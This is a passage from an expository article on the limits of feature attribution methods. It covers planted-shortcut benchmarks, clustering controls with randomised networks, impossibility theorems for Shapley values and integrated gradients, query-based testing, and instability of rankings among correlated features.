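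Yang and Kim compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and other methods, and found that their ranking differed across the three scores. A method that distinguishes the two networks well can still assign too much importance to irrelevant objects in one of them.

### Planting a feature doesn't make a network use it

Checking what each network uses is essential. For example, the network trained on the tagged horse photographs hardly used the tag. Scoring maps on the assumption that it did would have penalised faithful maps for not highlighting it.

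A second experiment by Yang and Kim shows that the degree of reliance can also differ from what the design suggests. They trained ten scene networks. For the first, only bamboo forests always contained a dog; for the others, the dog appeared in two classes, then three, and so on up to all ten. The dog is less useful for identifying any one class when more classes share it, so Yang and Kim expected reliance on it to decline step by step. To check, they tested each network on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

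The accuracies suggest two levels of reliance on the dog instead of ten. When one to six classes contained the dog, leaving it out lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points, with no steady trend. When seven or more classes contained it, accuracy changed by at most 2 points. A method that gives the dog the same attribution in the first and fourth networks could therefore be right, since the drops were 19 and 20 points. Measuring the change in probability might reveal finer differences.

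Even a network that clearly relies on the object may use only part of it. If the object network recognises dogs by their ears, a faithful map highlights the ears and assigns little importance to the rest of the dog. Its average over the whole dog is then low, so a less faithful map that highlights the entire dog gets a better score. Editing the ears and the body separately would show which map was right.

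Pasted objects also make the task easier than it is in most real audits. They are large, have a sharp outline and occupy known pixels, so a method only has to highlight the right place. Shortcuts such as a colour cast have no outline, and a map can't separate them from whatever else occupies the same pixels. Failing to highlight a pasted dog is a reason to doubt a method in general, but highlighting it is little evidence that the method can detect reliance on colour or texture.

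### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Someone scoring a benchmark knows where the planted feature is and can compare a network that needs it with one that doesn't. An analyst looking for an unknown shortcut usually has only one network and doesn't know where to look. Finding the shortcut then depends on whether the analyst notices the feature in the map and concludes that something is wrong.

When few networks rely on a feature, false positives can make an attribution map weak evidence of reliance. Suppose 10% of networks rely on a tag in the corner of the image. An attribution method highlights the tag in 90% of those networks, but also in 60% of the others, because the lettering has strong edges. Of the networks whose maps highlight the tag, only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or 14%, rely on it. An analyst who already suspects the tag can remove it and measure the effect, but one who doesn't will see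 highlighted edges all over the image and have no particular reason to test the tag.

A fair test of this needs participants who don't know which shortcut the researchers planted, and some networks with no shortcut. If every network had a shortcut, a participant who always reported a problem would get a perfect score.

### Consequences for clustering maps

SpRAy groups images by their attribution maps, so its clusters can reflect anything in those maps, not only the network's strategy. If the maps partly trace edges, photographs with a printed tag in the same corner will have similar maps there even if the network ignores the tag. The photographs may then form a clean cluster only because they look alike. The horse photographs themselves clustered less clearly than their maps, which counts against this explanation for them.

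One control that takes little compute is to randomise all the network's weights, recompute the attribution maps for the same images and cluster the maps with the same settings. The analyst then compares the new clusters with the original ones. If the tagged images still cluster together, the original cluster isn't evidence that the network learned to use the tag. If they no longer do, the trained weights probably contributed to the original cluster.

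Choosing an attribution method for clustering by its similarity score after randomisation would be a mistake, because noise improves that score but blurs the clusters. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between stability, meaning that a map contains little noise, and sensitivity, meaning that maps for different outputs differ. Its analysis compares a method's maps for all the outputs of one network on one image, so it needs no random network.

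They scale each map so that its attributions add up to 1, put the maps side by side in a table and compute the table's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. These measure how much independent variation the maps contain. The combined score is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁.

If both classes in a two-class network get the map (0.5, 0.5) for a two-pixel image, the singular values are 1 and 0, and the score is 1, the lowest possible. If one class gets (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), both singular values are 1 and the score is 1.41. But two unrelated noisy maps of equal magnitude would also score about 1.41, so an analyst should check σ₁ separately, because a large σ₁ is a sign of instability.

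LRP's γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, allows some control over this. Let c be the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions to any neuron in a layer. Maess and colleagues show that the layer can amplify the total absolute relevance by at most

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ).

With c = 0.5, the limit is 3 when γ is 0 and 1.67 when γ is 1. Over ten such layers, raising γ from 0 to 1 lowers the limit from about 59,000 to 165. A higher γ therefore reduces noise and should make clusters easier to find, but too high a value can make the maps for different classes nearly identical. Running the clustering at several values of γ, with the randomised network as a control each time, would show whether a group depends on the choice of γ.

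## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

Tests with randomised networks and planted features can show that an attribution method fails in particular cases. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for some questions about how a network responds to a change in its input, the scores from a whole family of methods can be no better than random guessing. These include Shapley values and integrated gradients, which people often trust because they have proven mathematical properties. The proof relies on two of those properties, completeness and linearity.

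### Completeness and linearity

Both properties involve a baseline, which can be a single reference image or a whole set of images, such as the training set.

A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where φⱼ is the attribution of feature j and X is a random input from the baseline. This is essentially what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

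Linearity concerns networks whose output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. A method is linear if each feature's attribution is then the same as if its own function fⱼ were the whole network. Combining the two properties gives, for such a network,

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

Every complete and linear method therefore gives the same attribution here, which depends only on the function's value at the current input and its average over the baseline.

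### Same attribution, opposite effects

Suppose a model has one feature, which takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often in the baseline. The table gives the outputs of three such models.

| Feature value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model f | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Model g | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model h | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Models f and g each have an average output of 1 and output 2 when the feature is 0, so the feature's attribution at 0 is 2 − 1 = 1 in both. But moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises f's output by 1 and lowers g's by 2. An analyst can't work out from the attribution which will happen, but can find out by running the model once with the feature at 1.

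Model h has the same outputs as f at −1, 0 and 1, but its average is 2, so the attribution at 0 is zero. Someone who concluded from this that the feature has no effect would be wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred that eligibility criteria had no effect on survival because their Shapley values were near zero.

A different baseline doesn't necessarily help. If −2 is the only baseline and straight lines join the outputs in the table, integrated gradients gives the feature an attribution of 2 in all three models.

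### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem, an analyst wants to know which of two behaviours a network shows when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value, for example whether the output stays constant or rises. The analyst sees only the attributions and may use any rule to decide, including a random one.

Two probabilities measure the rule's success. Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "first behaviour", and sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "second behaviour", each for the least favourable network with that behaviour. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method,

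specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1.

The first assumption is that the feature can take values beyond the range the analyst asks about, and that some baseline inputs have such values. The second is that the class of possible networks includes functions that follow either behaviour within that range and straight lines outside it. Large enough networks of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can represent such functions.

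The proof constructs two networks that the analyst can't tell apart:

1. Start with a function of feature j alone that follows the first behaviour within the range.
2. Continue it outside the range with a straight line. Changing the line's slope changes the average over the baseline but not the behaviour near the image.
3. Choose the slope that makes the attribution zero.
4. Do the same for the second behaviour.

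Any rule based on attributions must treat these two networks identically. If the rule outputs "second behaviour" with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p, so they sum to at most 1. Model h works similarly, since its output at 2 changes the attribution at 0 without changing the model's behaviour near 0.

The proof as it stands applies to class scores but not to probabilities, because the straight line may have to reach very large outputs and probabilities can't exceed 1. The problem can still occur with probabilities, though. Dividing every output in the table by 10 gives valid probabilities, and f and g still share an attribution.

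The theorem applies to Shapley values and integrated gradients because both satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey misread it when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### From the worst case to trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a class of functions too simple for the theorem to cover, as their first response to the objection that training might never produce the awkward networks in the proof. One example is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline consists of −0.9 and 0.9 in equal shares, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, but the attribution is 0.19a − 1. When a = 1, the output rises with x at that point, yet the attribution is −0.81. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs for about 31% of draws of a. Bilodeau and colleagues prove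 that this share is at least a quarter for a range of baselines.

They also tested trained networks, using ten CNNs and 20 test images for each of three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the pixel gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the pixel. Predictions from Shapley values and integrated gradients were little better than guessing.

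On images, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME also did about as well as guessing. None of them is complete and linear, so the theorem can't fully explain the image results. Single pixels usually have tiny effects, which are hard for any method to predict, so the experiment provides little evidence about a watermark that covers hundreds of pixels. On tables of data with few features, the same three methods sometimes did much better than guessing.

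### Questions the theorem leaves open

Attributions give correct answers to some questions. In the one-feature example, the attribution of 1 is exactly how much f falls on average when a random baseline value replaces the 0. The theorem doesn't apply to this question, because it requires baseline values outside the range of changes under study. With several features, even this interpretation can be wrong. The horse's head had a Shapley value of 0.4, although hiding it lowered the probability by only 0.1.

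The gradient reliably distinguishes networks that barely respond to a small enough change in one feature from those that respond clearly. Shapley values and integrated gradients can still fail at this, because they also depend on the output at distant baseline inputs. All these methods recover the behaviour of a linear network exactly.

The theorem does not cover occlusion, RISE or Grad-CAM. As stated, it does not cover LRP either, because LRP's scores add up to the output itself rather than to a difference from a baseline. This does not prove that these methods are reliable.

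Bilodeau and colleagues also discuss proofs of other failures. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that complete attributions for a piecewise linear network can't depend only on the weights that apply at the current input. Fokkema and colleagues showed that, near a decision boundary, methods whose attributions vary continuously with the input can be wrong about which way to change a feature.

### How many queries a direct answer takes

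Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on changed inputs. They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can change at most L times as fast as the input. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether moving p features by up to δ can ever raise the output by ε or more. With n random queries, the sensitivity is

1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)^p)^n,

and there are no false alarms for a network whose output never rises. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give over 90% sensitivity for one pixel. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000, though their formula gives about 22,000.

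The formula doesn't account for effects at the edge of the tested range. If the output rises only when all ten pixels are near their most extreme values, a random query detects the effect with a probability of 0.2¹⁰ instead of 0.4¹⁰, and reaching 90% sensitivity takes over 22 million queries. With three values per pixel, an evenly spaced grid is certain to detect any such effect, using 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries for ten pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of queries needed by any method that relies on querying the network, which is about 920 here.

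These numbers are large because the question covers every combination of pixel values. Testing the effect of replacing a tag with a particular patch takes only two runs per image, one with the tag and one with the patch, plus runs for control edits. The result applies to that replacement and those images.

### Correlated features

For replacing the hidden features in a Shapley value, Sarpong and Commey distinguish two main options. Let S be the set of visible features. The marginal option fills in the hidden features from the baseline without regard to the visible ones:

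v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The conditional option uses only inputs that share the visible features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues covers the marginal version, which is more common in practice.

For example, suppose half the photographs in a dataset show both a tag and a meadow, and the other half show neither. Three networks all output 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The table gives the Shapley values for a photograph with both features.

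| What the output depends on | Marginal: tag, meadow | Conditional: tag, meadow | Drop when only the tag is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Meadow | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| Average of both | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |

The conditional values measure how informative a feature is about the output. They are the same for all three networks because the networks give the same output for every photograph in the dataset. The conditional values therefore give the meadow credit even in a network that does not use it.

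The marginal values distinguish the networks, but only by using images with a tag and no meadow. The dataset contains no such images, so they may be off-distribution for a real network. Inpainting is closer to the conditional option, which is why it can restore a removed tag.

All three networks are equally accurate, but they rely on different features, and their marginal attributions correctly reflect this. The difference becomes a problem when someone assumes that an explanation of one network holds for another trained on the same data.

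### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, turn this into a theorem about rankings. They prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model.
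- Complete: it ranks every pair of features.

Here, "faithful" means agreeing with the attributions, whether or not they match what the output depends on, and "complete" does not refer to attributions adding up.

The theorem assumes that for every pair of features in a correlated group, there are two models that rank the pair in opposite orders. The proof follows directly from this assumption. The tag network ranks the tag first and the meadow network ranks the meadow first, so any single ranking that places one feature above the other must contradict one of the networks.

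The proof therefore depends mostly on the assumption, which doesn't require the two models to be equally accurate. A separate result in the preprint shows that equally accurate models with opposite orders exist if swapping the two features leaves the data statistically unchanged. The claim that ordinary random training will produce both orders rests partly on an argument that Caraker and colleagues call informal. They checked their proofs with the software Lean, but this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

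The preprint's experiments mostly use tables of numbers rather than images. In a breast cancer dataset, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between 50 retrained tree-based models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In a set of loan records, no correlated pair was unstable, even at a correlation of 0.86. The preprint's description of such rankings as a coin flip therefore applies only when the correlated features are also about equally important.

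Some of the variation in the breast cancer results came from using different test data for each model. With the same test data for every model, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but an auditor usually has to assess one network. Averaging the marginal values of the three networks in the table gives the tag and the meadow 0.25 each. That tie would mislead an auditor assessing the network that relies entirely on the tag.

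### Reporting the choices behind an attribution

Many of these ambiguities are harder to spot when a heatmap appears without the settings that produced it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. Authors who follow it state the assumptions behind their method, which the survey groups into five choices. The last column gives examples of what an image study might report.

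| Choice | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Pixels from random training images replace the region (marginal) |
| Reference | What is the image compared with? | A black image |
| Path | Which images lie between the reference and the input? | A straight line from black to the photograph |
| Perturbation distribution | Which changed images count as nearby? | 1,000 samples, with each superpixel hidden half the time |
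| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | The "horse" score, using LRP's ε-rule |

Not every choice applies to every method. Integrated gradients needs a reference and a path, for instance, while LIME needs a perturbation distribution.

Reporting these choices lets others repeat the calculation and see why two maps disagree. But the reported choices and the attributions would both be the same for models f and g.
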